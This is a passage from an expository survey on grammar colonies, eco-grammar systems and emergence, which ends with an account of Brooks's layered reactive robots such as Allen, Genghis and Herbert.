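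Another of Kelemenová's colonies does need the general stop. It starts from the string ABC and generates aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which has equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. One pair of components adds a's at A, another adds b's at B and a third adds c's at C. In any round, A, B or C can turn into X instead of adding a letter. Three components react to X, and each erases one. If only one or two of the letters have turned into X, there aren't enough X's for all three components and the derivation stops, so A, B and C must all turn into X in the same round. With local jamming, an early X would stay where it was until the other two appeared, and the numbers of a's, b's and c's could differ.

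The weakly competitive mode can enforce the opposite. Kelemenová changes two of the three components for X so that they turn it into Y, which no component can rewrite. A single X can still disappear if the third component rewrites it. But if two or three X's are present together, at least one becomes Y, and the string can never be finished. The letters must therefore stop in different rounds, and the finished strings are exactly those in which the numbers of a's, b's and c's are all different.

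Weakly competitive colonies can also generate ww, using dead symbols in a similar way. More generally, for every strongly competitive colony there is a weakly competitive one that generates the same language. The converse has been an open problem since 1998, and Kelemenová still listed it as open in 2020.

### Missing and unreliable components

In 2008 Kelemen asked what happens to models like these if some components fail or take part only at random, as when real robots break down or real ants are idle. He suggested giving the rewriting rules degrees of reliability and comparing the resulting language with that of the intact system, but admitted that there were almost no answers yet. Mathematicians had begun to study the problem. Gašo (2000), in *Unreliable Colonies*, treated colonies whose components act one at a time. Cavaliere, Mardare and Sedwards (2008), in *A multiset-based model of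 synchronizing agents*, studied a related model whose agents act on unordered collections of symbols instead of strings, and called a system robust if it keeps some core behaviour when agents disappear or rules fail.

The examples above show that the effect of losing a component depends on the rule of combination. In the basic mode, the loss can remove strings from the language but never add any, because every derivation that remains was possible before. It can still remove every string, as in the colony for aⁿbⁿ, which produces nothing if either component is missing. A spare copy of each component would protect this colony completely against a single loss without changing its language. A component can also miss some of its turns in this mode without affecting the language, provided it eventually acts, because its start symbol stays in the string until then.

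In the strongly competitive colony for ww, the second copies are not spares. Removing one copy of a component has these effects:

| Missing copy | Finished strings |
|---|---|
| one of the two for A | none |
| one of the two for B | ww, but with 1s only |
| one of the two for C | ww, but with 0s only |
| one of the two for X | ww, as before |

Losing any one component never makes this colony produce a wrong string, so the colony is robust if its core behaviour is never to write two halves that differ, but not if it must be able to copy every string. An extra copy of a component can do as much harm as a missing one. With a third component for A, the starting string AA would have too few A's, and the colony would stop before its first step.

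The colony for aⁿbⁿcⁿ does worse. If it loses one of its three components for X, it produces nothing, because the remaining two can never remove exactly three X's. If it loses two, it produces strings again, but with any number of a's, followed by any number of b's and then any number of c's. The remaining component for X erases each X as it appears, and nothing makes the three letters finish together.

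## Whether the colony result shows emergence or rationality

On their own, two components can write only aB, Ab and b, but when they share a string they generate the infinite language aⁿbⁿ. Freund and colleagues regard this as emergence, meaning that the whole behaves in a way that its parts do not, either singly or when their behaviours are added up. Whether they are right depends on how one adds up behaviours. Even if they are, emergence alone does not make a system rational.

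### Design, observation and surprise

Researchers in artificial life, who build systems with lifelike behaviour in computers and robots, have often called a result emergent simply because they didn't expect it. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a stricter test. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which relies on a human judge instead of a definition. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

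1. Design: somebody built the system by describing local interactions between its components in one vocabulary, L1.
2. Observation: an observer who knows the design completely describes the behaviour of the whole in a different vocabulary, L2.
3. Surprise: the observer finds it hard to see how the interactions described in L1 cause the behaviour described in L2.

A moment's astonishment is not enough. What matters is how hard the observer has to work to connect the two descriptions.

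Langton's ant, a simulated ant on a grid of black and white cells, passes the test. It switches the colour of each cell it lands on, turning right if the cell was white and left if it was black. After thousands of moves it starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends for ever in one direction. A wall-following robot fails, because Ronald and colleagues think that anyone who knows its two behaviours, seeking walls and avoiding obstacles, can easily deduce the result. Simulated birds that flock by following three steering rules clearly passed in 1987, but arguably no longer do, because computer animators have made the technique familiar. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, accept that emergence can fade in this way as engineers come to understand a method.

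The verdicts on the ant and the robot do not depend on rationality, since the ant passes with a highway that serves no purpose and the robot fails even though following a wall is useful.

Freund and colleagues apply the test to the colony for aⁿbⁿ and conclude that colonies pass. The designer describes components that together produce three strings, but an observer of the whole colony has to describe an infinite language. In their view, describing finite and infinite languages requires different vocabularies. For instance, one can easily decide whether a string belongs to a finite language by looking through the list, but for an infinite language the question may be difficult or even impossible to answer.

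The first two conditions hold, but the third is doubtful. Anyone who follows the derivation for a few steps can see why the numbers of a's and b's match. The wall-following robot failed by this standard, so this colony should fail too. The theorem that basic colonies generate every context-free language is less obvious, but it also has a short proof.

The colony also fails the philosopher Mark Bedau's criterion for weak emergence, which *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015) describes. Bedau calls a property of the whole weakly emergent if it follows from the interactions of the parts but can be derived only by simulation. One example comes from the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. A certain five-cell pattern takes 1,103 steps to settle down, and the practical way to find this out is to run it. The colony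 for aⁿbⁿ does not meet the criterion because we can work out what it generates without a simulation.

### Adding up languages

Freund and colleagues found the test too imprecise for mathematics, so they proposed a measure that doesn't need an observer. People often say that emergence makes the whole more than the sum of its parts. To make this exact, Freund and colleagues define the sum of the components' languages as all the languages that one can construct from them with certain standard operations.

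| Operation | What it does |
|---|---|
| Non-erasing morphism | replaces each letter by a fixed string of one or more letters |
| Inverse morphism | finds every string that a given code turns into a string of the language (the code may delete letters) |
| Intersection with a regular language | keeps only the strings that fit a regular pattern |
| Union | pools two languages |
| Concatenation | joins a string from one language to a string from another |
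| Kleene plus | joins one or more strings from the same language |

A family of languages is closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members always gives another member. A trio is closed under the first three operations in the table, a semi-AFL is closed under those three and union, and an AFL (abstract family of languages) is closed under all six. A system shows no emergence if its language belongs to the smallest trio that contains its components' languages. It shows AFL emergence if its language lies outside the smallest AFL that contains them.

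A small change to the colony for aⁿbⁿ removes the emergence. Give the component that reacts to B the list {A, b} instead of {Ab, b}. The colony now generates aⁿb, any positive number of a's followed by one b. This language is infinite, but one can construct it from the list {A, b} in three steps:

1. Take a code that turns x into b and deletes z. The strings of x's and z's that it turns into A or b are those with exactly one x and any number of z's.
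2. Keep only the strings in which one or more z's come first and the x comes last.
3. Replace z by a and x by b.

No such construction works for aⁿbⁿ, because it isn't a regular language. The components' lists are finite and therefore regular, and all six operations turn regular languages into regular languages. The original colony therefore shows AFL emergence. The altered one shows none, although it also gets infinitely many strings from finite lists. So the new measure does not count the jump from finite to infinite as emergence, though that jump was the source of the surprise when Freund and colleagues applied the older test.

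Aleš Kubík proposed a simpler measure, which Szabo and Teo describe before offering their own. He takes everything the agents produce together, subtracts everything they could produce without interacting, and calls the remainder emergent. Plain subtraction would class aⁿb as emergent too, because neither component writes any of its strings alone. Szabo and Teo object that Kubík's definition is too broad and that the sets become too large to compute.

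Closure also has a weakness, because the result depends on which operations are allowed. Suppose these also include the intersection of any two languages and morphisms that erase letters, and that one component generates every string of a's and b's followed by its mirror image. Freund and colleagues point out that the sum then contains every language whose strings a program can list, so no system with that component could show emergence.

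### The scores

This classification is also too coarse for colonies. Any colony that shows emergence shows AFL emergence, because the components' lists are regular. Freund and colleagues therefore add a score, which is the number of levels by which the whole rises above its parts in a chosen hierarchy. They use Chomsky's hierarchy with the linear languages added, so the levels are regular (1), linear (2), context-free (3), context-sensitive (4) and recursively enumerable (5). A linear language has a context-free grammar in which each rule produces at most one nonterminal, and the recursively enumerable languages are those of unrestricted grammars.

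The components of a colony are at level 1. Sequential colonies, whose components act one at a time as in the basic mode, reach level 3, so their score is 3 − 1 = 2. Parallel colonies can generate languages at level 4, so their score is 4 − 1 = 3.

These scores describe the best that a class of colonies can do, and a particular colony may score less. The altered colony for aⁿb scores 0. The original lists, {aB} for A and {Ab, b} for B, can score 1, 2 or 3, depending on the starting string and the rule of combination:

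| Start | Components | Rule | Language | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one of each | basic | aⁿbⁿ | 1 |
| AA | one of each | basic | aⁿbⁿaᵐbᵐ | 2 |
| AA | two of each | strongly competitive | aⁿbⁿaⁿbⁿ | 3 |

With two A's and the basic rule, the halves grow independently, so n and m can differ. The strongly competitive rule keeps the halves equal, as it did for ww. The lists are the same throughout, so the increase from 1 to 3 cannot come from more capable components.

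The size of the score also depends on which language families the hierarchy includes. If finite languages had a level below the regular ones, every class of colonies would score one higher. Freund and colleagues leave them out because they use only families closed under at least the three trio operations, and one of these, inverse morphism, can turn a finite language into an infinite one.

Sequential colonies get an infinite score on another hierarchy, which ranks context-free languages by index. A language's index is the smallest number k for which some context-free grammar can derive each of its strings with at most k nonterminals present at any step. The linear languages have index 1, while some context-free languages, such as the language of properly nested brackets, have no finite index. A colony's components have index 1, but colonies can generate every context-free language, including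 those with no finite index.

Freund and colleagues say that the surprise is only partly justified. The index counts nonterminals, but a symbol that is terminal for one component may be the start symbol of another. For example, a component that replaces A by BB has index 1 because both B's are terminal for that component, even though another component in the colony still has to rewrite them. The components therefore start from a low level partly because of how one classifies their symbols. The score of 2 on the Chomsky hierarchy is safer, since classifying the symbols differently would not make a finite list infinite.

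They still find the colonies' behaviour surprising, but they also examine a kind of system in which terminals always stay terminals. Each grammar has its own string and can request a copy of another's. In their example, one grammar writes a's while another writes b's at the same pace. The first then requests the b's and attaches them to its a's. Repeating this produces a series of blocks, each with equal numbers of a's and b's. The language has index 2, which gives a score of 1. How high such systems can score with regular components was an open problem.

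### A grammar with its rules sorted into groups

A sceptic can object that the colony result only redescribes something familiar, since Nederhof's translation shows that a basic colony is a context-free grammar with its rules sorted into groups. One could also call the two rules S → aSb and S → ab agents. Each writes a single string, and together they generate aⁿbⁿ, so they score 1, as the colony does. Calling the rules agents makes this sound like a discovery about societies without changing what the grammar generates.

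The best reply is that the grouping matters under other rules of combination, as it did for the powers of two in the terminal mode. Nederhof gives another example in that mode. The string ABABA eventually becomes cᵏbcᵏbcᵏ, with three equal runs of c's, because one component replaces A by CA and another replaces A by C. A single component with both strings in its list could make the runs unequal. (Unlike Păun, Nederhof lets a component write its own start symbol.)

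This reply works for the terminal mode and for parallel colonies, but it attributes the result to the rule of combination. The objection still holds for basic colonies. Components with finite lists are enough to generate any context-free language, but this is an old fact about grammars, and we learn little about agents from it.

### The string as unlimited memory

The shared string, which serves as the components' external memory, can grow without limit. If it could hold at most ten symbols, the colony for aⁿbⁿ could produce only five strings, from ab to aaaaabbbbb. A finite language is regular, so the score would fall from 1 to 0. The same happens to every colony under any fixed limit. The emergence that Freund and colleagues measure therefore requires unlimited external memory.

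A defender can answer that the string does nothing by itself. It starts as the single letter A, and the components write the rest. Robots and insects also act in surroundings they can change, so a model of reactive agents that left out the environment would be less realistic. This is a good defence of the claim that reactive parts can do things with an environment that they can't do alone, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that the parts do these things by themselves. Also, no real floor or nest has room for unlimited records.

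### What can happen and what does happen

The most serious objection to reading the result as evidence of rationality is that a colony's generated language shows what the colony could produce but leaves open what it will produce. Freund and colleagues say that a system's language describes its behaviour, or "competence". Linguists use that word for what a speaker is able to say, as opposed to what she actually says.

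Suppose the component that reacts to B tosses a fair coin to choose between Ab and b. The colony then produces aⁿbⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, so someone who wanted aaabbb would get it once in eight attempts on average. If the component always chose b, the colony would produce only ab, and if it always chose Ab, the colony would never finish. The language of the colony is aⁿbⁿ in all three cases, because its definition does not depend on how the components choose. Generative power is therefore not the same as pursuing a goal.

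However, a language also shows what can't happen. Whatever the components choose, the colony never finishes a string with unequal numbers of a's and b's, just as the toy beetle never leaves the table. One component upsets the balance by adding an a, and the other restores it by adding a b, much as the turner averts the danger that the mover creates. The colony might therefore seem to have low-level rationality.

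It still doesn't meet Kelemen's conditions, because no component has both a better and a worse act to choose from. The component that reacts to A has only one act. The component that reacts to B has two, but both restore the balance, so neither is better. If we add a worse option by changing its list to {Ab, b, A}, the colony can use it:

A ⇒ aB ⇒ aA ⇒ aaB ⇒ aab

Nothing in the model makes a component prefer the better string. The original colony keeps the numbers equal only because its designer left the bad options out of the lists. Because the options aren't ranked, the colony's choices can't be judged coherent or incoherent. The colony also can't adopt a different goal unless somebody rewrites the lists.

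The colony also cannot repair damage. If something other than a component erased one b from aaAbb, the components would carry on as before, and the finished string would be missing one b.

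## Eco-grammar systems and a trained community of robots

The string in a colony changes only when a component rewrites it, so nothing from outside disturbs the components' work. The components also have no inner states. In 1994 Erzsébet Csuhaj-Varjú, Kelemen, Kelemenová and Păun introduced the eco-grammar system, which adds both outside disturbances and inner states, and in 1997 they published a detailed account of it. They had ecosystems in mind, where grass grows whether or not anything eats it and a hungry animal behaves differently from a full one.

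*Grammar systems theory* points out that agents with inner states are not purely reactive. Eco-grammar systems are therefore relevant to the original question mainly through versions without inner states and comparisons that show what inner states contribute.

### How an eco-grammar system works

The environment is a string, and so is the inner state of each agent. The full definition has these elements:

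| Element | Role |
|---|---|
| w_E | the current string of the environment |
| P_E | rules by which the environment changes by itself |
| wᵢ | the inner state of agent i |
| Pᵢ | rules by which that inner state changes |
| Rᵢ | action rules, with which agent i changes the environment |
| φᵢ | picks the rules in Pᵢ that the current environment allows |
| ψᵢ | picks the rules in Rᵢ that the current inner state allows |

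All agents and the environment share the same clock. At each step, every agent rewrites one symbol of the environment, the environment's own rules rewrite all the others, and the agents' inner states change. Such an agent is close to Wooldridge's agent with internal states.

Kelemen and Kelemenová, in *Artificial Evolution*, give an example with one agent whose inner state they leave out. The environment has the rules a → ab and b → b, so every a produces a new b at each step. The agent has one action rule, b → a, which it applies here to the last b in the string. Two steps from abbbb look like this:

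abbbb ⇒ abbbba ⇒ abbbbaab

In step 1, the agent turns the last b into an a, while the environment turns the original a into ab and leaves the other three b's alone. In step 2, each of the two a's produces a b, and the agent again turns the last b into an a.

Without the agent, the string has n + 5 symbols after n steps. With the agent, it has 5 + n(n + 1)/2. After ten steps that is 60 symbols instead of 15, although the agent only replaces one symbol with another. The extra growth comes from the environment, where each a that the agent makes goes on producing b's for ever.

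Kelemen and Kelemenová then study a mutation in the agent's rule. If the agent erases a b at each step instead of turning it into an a, the growth stops. The string stays at abbbb, since the a replaces each b that the agent removes. A second agent makes the system less fragile. Two agents with the original rule produce 105 symbols in ten steps, and if one of them erases b's from the start, the string still reaches 50.

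The paper describes the mutated agent as "permanently wrong", but the agent comes close to low-level rationality because it keeps the string at five symbols in an environment that would otherwise grow. It falls short because, like the turner on Kelemen's table, it has only one possible act.

### An agent that repairs damage

A small extension of the example gives the agent a second act and an inner state, which is either I (idle) or C (cut). In state I, the agent replaces one b with another b, which changes nothing. In state C, it erases one b. The next inner state is C if the current string has at least five symbols, and I otherwise.

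| Step | Environment | Inner state | What the agent does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | abbbb | I | nothing |
| 1 | abbbbb | C | erases a b |
| 2 | abbbbb | C | erases a b |

The string then stays at six symbols. Suppose something outside the system removes three b's after step 2, leaving abb. The agent is still in state C, so it erases one more b, which the a replaces. It then switches to state I and lets the string grow, and the string is back at six symbols four steps after the damage. The mutated agent would have kept it at abb forever.

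This agent has low-level rationality in Kelemen's sense, apart from one mistake after the damage. At any given time, one of its two acts serves the aim better, and the agent usually performs that one. The colony for aⁿbⁿ could not prefer one option to another or repair damage.

However, the inner state causes the mistake, because it depends on the string as it was one step earlier. A purely reactive agent that erased a b whenever the current string had at least six symbols would recover in three steps instead of four. The repair is possible because the act depends on the length of the string.

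The example also has the same gap as Kelemen's beetle. The function φ has to use the whole string to determine that it has five symbols, and the definition simply assumes that it can. A designer can put as much intelligence into φ and ψ as the task requires, so an eco-grammar system's success is little evidence of what simple parts can do unless these functions are simple too.

### How little an agent needs for universal power

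Simple eco-grammar systems avoid this problem by dropping the inner states and the two functions. Their agents can use any of their action rules at any time, as in a colony, but the environment still changes by itself. Csima (2000), in *Two remarks on variants of simple eco-grammar systems*, proved that two modified versions can each generate every recursively enumerable language, that is, every language a computer program could generate. In one, the environment has several sets of rules and applies one set at each step. Universal power therefore does not require inner states, although here too it comes from the agents and a changing environment together.

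Related models reach the same level after equally small changes. In PM-colonies, the agents are symbols in the string and can insert, erase, replace or swap places with neighbouring symbols. Kelemenová reports that the original version cannot generate even some finite languages, because conflicts spread along chains of agents and a tie for the highest priority stops the whole chain. In the string AaBaA, where A has priority over B, the two A's block each other through the B between them. If agents conflict only when they are within two symbols of each other, both A's can act, and PM-colonies can generate every recursively enumerable language. P colonies use loose objects instead of a string. An agent typically holds two objects, which it can transform or exchange for objects outside. Kelemen and Kelemenová show in *On P Colonies, a Simple Bio-Chemically Inspired Model of Computation* that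 a single agent can compute whatever a general computer can, if it can try one exchange and fall back on another when the first is impossible. The fallback lets it detect that an object is absent, and so test whether a count has reached zero. Without it, a single agent is weaker. Cienciala, Ciencialová and Csuhaj-Varjú prove in *Towards P Colonies Processing Strings* that when the environment is a string, two agents are enough for every recursively enumerable language, up to a projection that removes auxiliary symbols.

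The universal computing power of a society of agents shows that a few fixed operations are enough for general computation when the environment provides unlimited storage, as was also true of the colonies. If one agent with an unlimited supply of objects is already a general computer, this power is not evidence that the society can do something its members cannot.

In 2007 Kelemen made a stronger claim, that eco-grammar systems of embodied agents can in certain situations go beyond what any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. This can't be true of a system whose rules and functions are all computable, since an ordinary computer could simulate it step by step. Any extra power would have to come from something uncomputable in the environment, the agents or the way they interact, so it would be odd to credit it to the agents' simple acts.

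### Systems of identical agents

The two components of the colony for aⁿbⁿ have different jobs, as do the mover and the turner in the beetle. An eco-grammar system is called a monoculture if all its agents have the same rules and start in the same inner state. Monocultures raise the question of whether a division of labour has to be built in.

Kelemenová describes several cases in which monocultures can do as much as systems with different agents. Monocultures can generate every finite language and simulate any eco-grammar system with a passive environment. If the environment's alphabet has only one letter, a single agent, which is trivially a monoculture, can do whatever several different agents can.

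Agents that all have the same rules can match any eco-grammar system if they may start in different inner states. Each agent has the rules of all the agents in the original system and uses its inner state, which serves as its memory, to select the right ones.

Purely reactive agents can't use this method because they have no inner state to serve as the badge. If they are identical, they can behave differently only by sensing different things or by choosing at random. Two identical robots at opposite ends of a room may do different jobs because their surroundings differ, but if they swap places, they also swap jobs.

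As of 2020, it was not known whether monocultures with a common starting state can generate every language that eco-grammar systems can, even if the monoculture may use a different number of agents. The best partial result is that for any language an eco-grammar system generates, some monoculture generates the same language with one string added. The added string is the monoculture's starting environment, which belongs to its language because the definition counts every state the environment passes through. If a suitable starting string could always be found within the original language, the two kinds of system would be equally powerful. Making the agents identical therefore has little or no effect on which strings the environment can become.

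The effect of adding agents also depends on which strings count. Kelemenová reports that in simple eco-grammar systems, the number of agents affects which languages are possible if every state of the environment counts. If only strings of terminal symbols count, this hierarchy of languages by number of agents collapses. It does not collapse for colonies in the basic mode.

### Robots that learn to build a truss

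None of these theorems involves a goal that the agents might reach more or less well. Sebestyén and Sosík (2007) connected eco-grammar systems to such a goal by modelling a community of cooperating robots that had to build a truss, a framework of bars joined at their ends, like those that support bridges and roofs. The task was NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

Sebestyén and Sosík call their robots "almost reactive". The robots interacted through a blackboard architecture, in which agents contribute to a shared record of the problem. They learned collectively by reinforcement, trying out actions and coming to favour those that led to rewards. Sebestyén and Sosík tested two learning algorithms in the same environment and found that the community could be trained to find a close-to-optimal solution.

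The model was meant for studying how rational behaviour emerges. *Multiple Robots in Space* (2004), an earlier conference paper on an adaptive multi-robot model of this kind, argued that eco-grammar systems let designers combine top-down and bottom-up design. Training by reward is a natural way to combine them, because the experimenters decide what counts as a good truss and the robots build it through local actions.

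The reward adds a ranking of better and worse results, which the colony lacked. But the ranking comes from the experimenters, so neither the robots nor the colony chose their own goal. The result is best understood as what Simon calls substantive rationality, because the finished truss suits the given goal well. It is not evidence that the robots can pursue a goal flexibly, which would require them to cope, once trained, with a different truss or a changed building site.

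The task's NP-completeness is also less impressive than it may sound. NP-completeness describes how a problem's difficulty grows over all possible cases, and a particular case with few bars may be easy. A close-to-optimal solution may also be easier to find than the best one, and for some NP-complete problems, simple methods reliably come close.

A purely reactive robot's design determines which tables of reactions are available to it, and training selects one. A robot that can distinguish ten local situations and has four possible acts in each has 4¹⁰ possible tables, or about a million. With most of them, it would presumably build nothing useful. If a good table is available but the robot starts with a bad one, the learning deserves most of the credit for the improvement. If every table is bad, perhaps because two places that need different acts look the same to the robot, training that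 only selects among these tables will not help.

Given Littman's result on memoryless policies, much of the difficult computation in such a system probably happens during training. The learning algorithm needs some record of past rewards, so a robot that is still learning is not purely reactive, even if it becomes so once learning stops and its reactions are fixed.

"Trained to find a solution" can also mean two different things. The training might produce robots that build a good truss whenever they start again. Or it might work as a search, in which the robots build one truss after another and the rewards guide them towards a good one. In a search, the robots mainly carry out trials, and the rationality lies in how the learning algorithm uses the results. Once robots have finished learning, their reactions themselves are well suited to the task, even though the robots did not work them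 out by reasoning.

One could distinguish these cases by switching off the learning and having the same robots build again from scratch, first on the original site and then on a new one. Success on the original site would show that the fixed reactions are enough to build that truss, while if the robots also succeeded on the new site, the training must have taught them more than how to build one structure.

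The word "almost" also matters, because a small inner state could make as much difference to the truss as one bit of memory made to the forgetful cart. Removing that state and retraining the robots would show how much they can do by reaction alone.

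## Robots built from layers of reactions

The idea of a society of reactive agents, which colonies of grammars are based on, came from real robots that had to cope with noisy sensors and cluttered rooms. Brooks introduced the subsumption architecture in 1986 because he wanted mobile robots to operate on their own for long periods.

When Brooks (1990) published *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, most robots turned sensor readings into a description of their surroundings, planned a series of actions from it, and then carried out the plan. No single stage could produce any behaviour without the others. Brooks instead built robots from layers, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles. The designer improves the robot by adding layers. The robot needs no detailed internal model because, in his phrase, "the world is its own best model". This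 model is always up to date, provided the robot senses the right things often enough.

Brooks had worked on planning and symbolic models in the early 1980s. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes a later interview in which Brooks explained why he changed his mind. An insect flies and navigates with about a hundred thousand neurons, and he thought it could not be doing the complicated mathematics his own programs required.

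### Suppression and inhibition

The layers consist of finite-state machines, devices with rules for switching between a fixed number of internal states. Brooks gave each machine registers, which hold the latest messages it has received, and timers. A new message or an expired timer can make the machine switch to another state or send a message. The machines share no memory.

A designer adds a layer by attaching new machines to the wires of the old ones, in one of two ways. With inhibition, a message from the new machine blocks the old wire for a short time. With suppression, the new message also replaces the old one, and the receiving machine handles it like a message from the original source. In most of Brooks's robots the clocks ticked every 0.04 seconds, and one message blocked a wire for two ticks. A machine that sends a message at every tick therefore keeps control of the wire until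 0.08 seconds after its last message.

The first version worked less well because one message could block a wire for a long, preset period. *A Behavior-Based Arm Controller* (Connell, 1988) describes the resulting bug. Suppose a high-priority machine's command blocks the wire for five seconds, but the robot finishes the action in two. If a low-priority machine sends its only command in the third second, that command is lost, even though the robot is free to carry it out. Connell instead made each machine repeat its command for as long as it applied, and the wire became free as soon as the repetition stopped.

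### A robot that wanders and avoids obstacles

Allen, the group's first robot, measured distances by sonar. Its lowest layer treated every echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. It added up these forces and moved the robot in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. A separate reflex halted the robot if it was moving forward and something was right in front of it. With this layer alone, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then moved away.

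The second layer made Allen wander. It chose a random heading every ten seconds or so, added the repulsive forces to it, and sent the sum to the motors, suppressing the first layer's signal. The halt reflex worked as before.

To illustrate which signal is stronger at each moment, suppose an obstacle d metres away pushes the robot back with strength 1/d², the wander layer steers it east with strength 1, and all the obstacles are to the east.

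| Situation | Avoid layer sends | Wander layer sends | What the motors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing nearby, no heading chosen yet | nothing | nothing | stay still |
| nothing nearby | nothing | east 1 | obey the wander layer: east 1 |
| wall 2 m away | west 0.25 | east 0.75 | obey the wander layer: east 0.75 |
| wall 1 m away | west 1 | 0 | obey the wander layer: stop |
| person 0.5 m away | west 4 | west 3 | obey the wander layer: west 3 |
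| same person, but the wander layer has failed | west 4 | nothing | obey the avoid layer after two ticks: west 4 |
| box lands 0.2 m ahead of the moving robot | west 25 | west 24 | obey the halt reflex, then the wander layer: west 24 |

Whenever the wander layer sends a command, that command takes priority, but the robot still backs away from the person because the layer adds the repulsion to its chosen heading. If the layer sent the heading unaltered, the robot would drive at the person until the halt reflex stopped it. The robot's sensible behaviour therefore depends on how the designer combined the two layers as well as on the layers themselves. The robot also gets stuck one metre from the wall, where the two forces cancel, and needs a new random heading to get away.

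*Brooks*, a 1994 survey page about his work, describes lower layers as taking precedence over higher ones, but in Brooks's own account the higher layer suppresses the lower one. The confusion is understandable, since the lower layer's halt reflex can still stop the robot whatever the higher layer sends.

Allen's third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them, suppressing the random heading. The lowest layer kept pushing the robot off course, so the third layer measured how far and in which direction the robot had actually travelled and corrected the heading, without receiving any report of the lowest layer's actions.

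Such a system needs very little computing power. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four one-bit sensors each, ran three layers on a single chip with 256 logic gates. Their third layer drove them towards moving objects, while the lowest layer stopped them from getting too close. The cars therefore followed objects at a short distance, although neither layer contained a rule for doing so.

### How Genghis walks

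Genghis was a one-kilogram, six-legged robot that walked over rough ground. It had twelve motors, and no part of its control system recorded the position of the body or even of a whole leg. Different parts of the control system sent messages to each motor's controller, which passed them on without reconciling them.

A simplified walker shows how reflexes in the legs can add up to walking. Each leg has a position, which is 0 if the leg points straight out from the body and positive if it points forward. The walker has three reflexes:

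1. A leg that receives a trigger lifts and swings forward by 6 units.
2. A leg that has finished its swing comes down.
3. If the six positions add up to more than 0, all the legs push back equally until the sum is 0.

The triggers go to the legs in turn. The table gives the positions after each trigger, once the legs have pushed back.

| Trigger to | Leg 1 | Leg 2 | Leg 3 | Leg 4 | Leg 5 | Leg 6 | Distance travelled |
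|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leg 1 | 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| leg 2 | 4 | 4 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| leg 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| leg 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 4 |
| leg 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −5 | 5 |
| leg 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

When leg 1 swings forward, the sum rises to 6, so every leg pushes back by 1. The feet are on the ground, so the push moves the body forward by 1. After six triggers the legs are back where they started, and the body has travelled 6 units. The same reflexes produce a different gait if the triggers go to legs 1, 3 and 5 together and then to legs 2, 4 and 6. The walker then covers the same distance in two rounds instead of six.

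Some of this requires coordination between the legs. The third reflex needs the positions of all six legs, and something has to send the triggers in the right order. So the reflexes explain how a step moves the body, but not why the legs take turns.

Genghis's designers added its abilities one at a time without altering the parts that already worked. The first layer made the robot stand up, and the next made it walk without using any sensors. Later layers used force sensors to adapt to rough ground and to lift the legs over obstacles. Two whiskers detected obstacles for the feet, and a tilt sensor switched off the adaptation to rough ground when that adaptation was unhelpful. Heat sensors then let the robot walk only when a person was present. The last layer turned the robot towards the person by changing how far particular sets of legs swung back, depending on where the heat came from. In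 the simplified walker, this would correspond to letting the legs on one side push back less than those on the other.

Brooks believed that Genghis coped well with rough ground because its control was widely distributed. This is plausible, since a stumbling leg could react without waiting for a central plan, but he did not compare this design with a central controller on the same body.

### How Herbert collects a can

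The robot Herbert wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. Connell programmed it, and the term "colony architecture" comes from his doctoral thesis, *A colony architecture for an artificial creature* (Connell, 1989). A laser scanner found can-shaped objects, and an arm on top of the robot picked them up. In the version Connell described in 1988, fifteen behaviours running on eight small processors controlled the arm.

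The hand reacted to five kinds of cue. An object between the fingers broke an infrared beam. Switches on the fingertips closed when the fingers hit something, and another in the wrist closed if something pushed the hand upwards. Two more infrared beams pointed forwards and crossed about five centimetres in front of the hand, so the robot could detect whether something was ahead and whether it was at the crossing point.

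In a successful collection from a table, each behaviour reacts to what an earlier one has done to the robot or its surroundings.

| What has changed | Behaviour that reacts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has lined up with a can and its wheels have stopped | ENGARDE | moves the hand up and out to the near edge of its working area |
| The hand has reached that edge, and ENGARDE has stopped sending | DESCEND | lowers the hand |
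| The fingertips have touched the table | BOUNCE and SURFACE | lift the hand, then move it forward and slightly down, so that it hops along the table |
| A forward beam has hit the can | EXTEND | moves the hand forward |
| The can is where the beams cross | OVER | moves the hand straight up |
| The hand has risen above the can, and the beams no longer hit it | EXTEND | keeps moving the hand forward for a short time |
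| The can has come between the fingers and broken their beam | GRAB and STOP | close the fingers and hold the arm still |
| The arm is still but not in its parking place | HOIST | lifts the can almost as high as the arm can reach, then pulls it back |
| The hand is back at the near edge, and HOIST has stopped sending | HOME | parks the arm |
| The arm is parked | the behaviours that drive the wheels | move the robot on |

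The robot's behaviours can coordinate through their physical effects, which Connell called communicating through the world. The behaviour that finds the can with the laser stops the robot in the right place without sending the arm a message, and the arm's behaviours react to the stationary wheels. Similarly, OVER moves the hand to a position from which the next forward movement will bring the can between the fingers, without sending them the can's location.

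This makes the system easy to extend. To make the arm retreat whenever it has been out for too long, a designer only has to add a behaviour that stops the arm. HOIST and HOME will then react as they do after a grasp. If the system used an internal wire for "retreat now" instead, the designer would have to know where the wire was and connect the new behaviour to it.

It also lets Herbert take advantage of luck. If somebody puts a can between its fingers, GRAB closes them and the arm retreats with the can, even though the robot skipped the search. A program that followed a fixed list of steps would need a special case for this.

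The disadvantage is that one physical event can mean several things. GRAB closes the fingers on anything that breaks the beam, including a person's hand. The person can get free by shaking the robot's hand, which closes the wrist switch and makes another behaviour, DEPOSIT, open the fingers. DEPOSIT is mainly for putting cans down. When the arm lowers a can onto a table, the contact pushes the hand upwards and closes the same switch. A stationary arm is also ambiguous, since it may have grasped a can or got stuck. Connell originally wrote HOME to make the arm give up when it was stuck, and then found that it would also bring back a can. This ambiguity is harmless because the arm should retreat in both cases.

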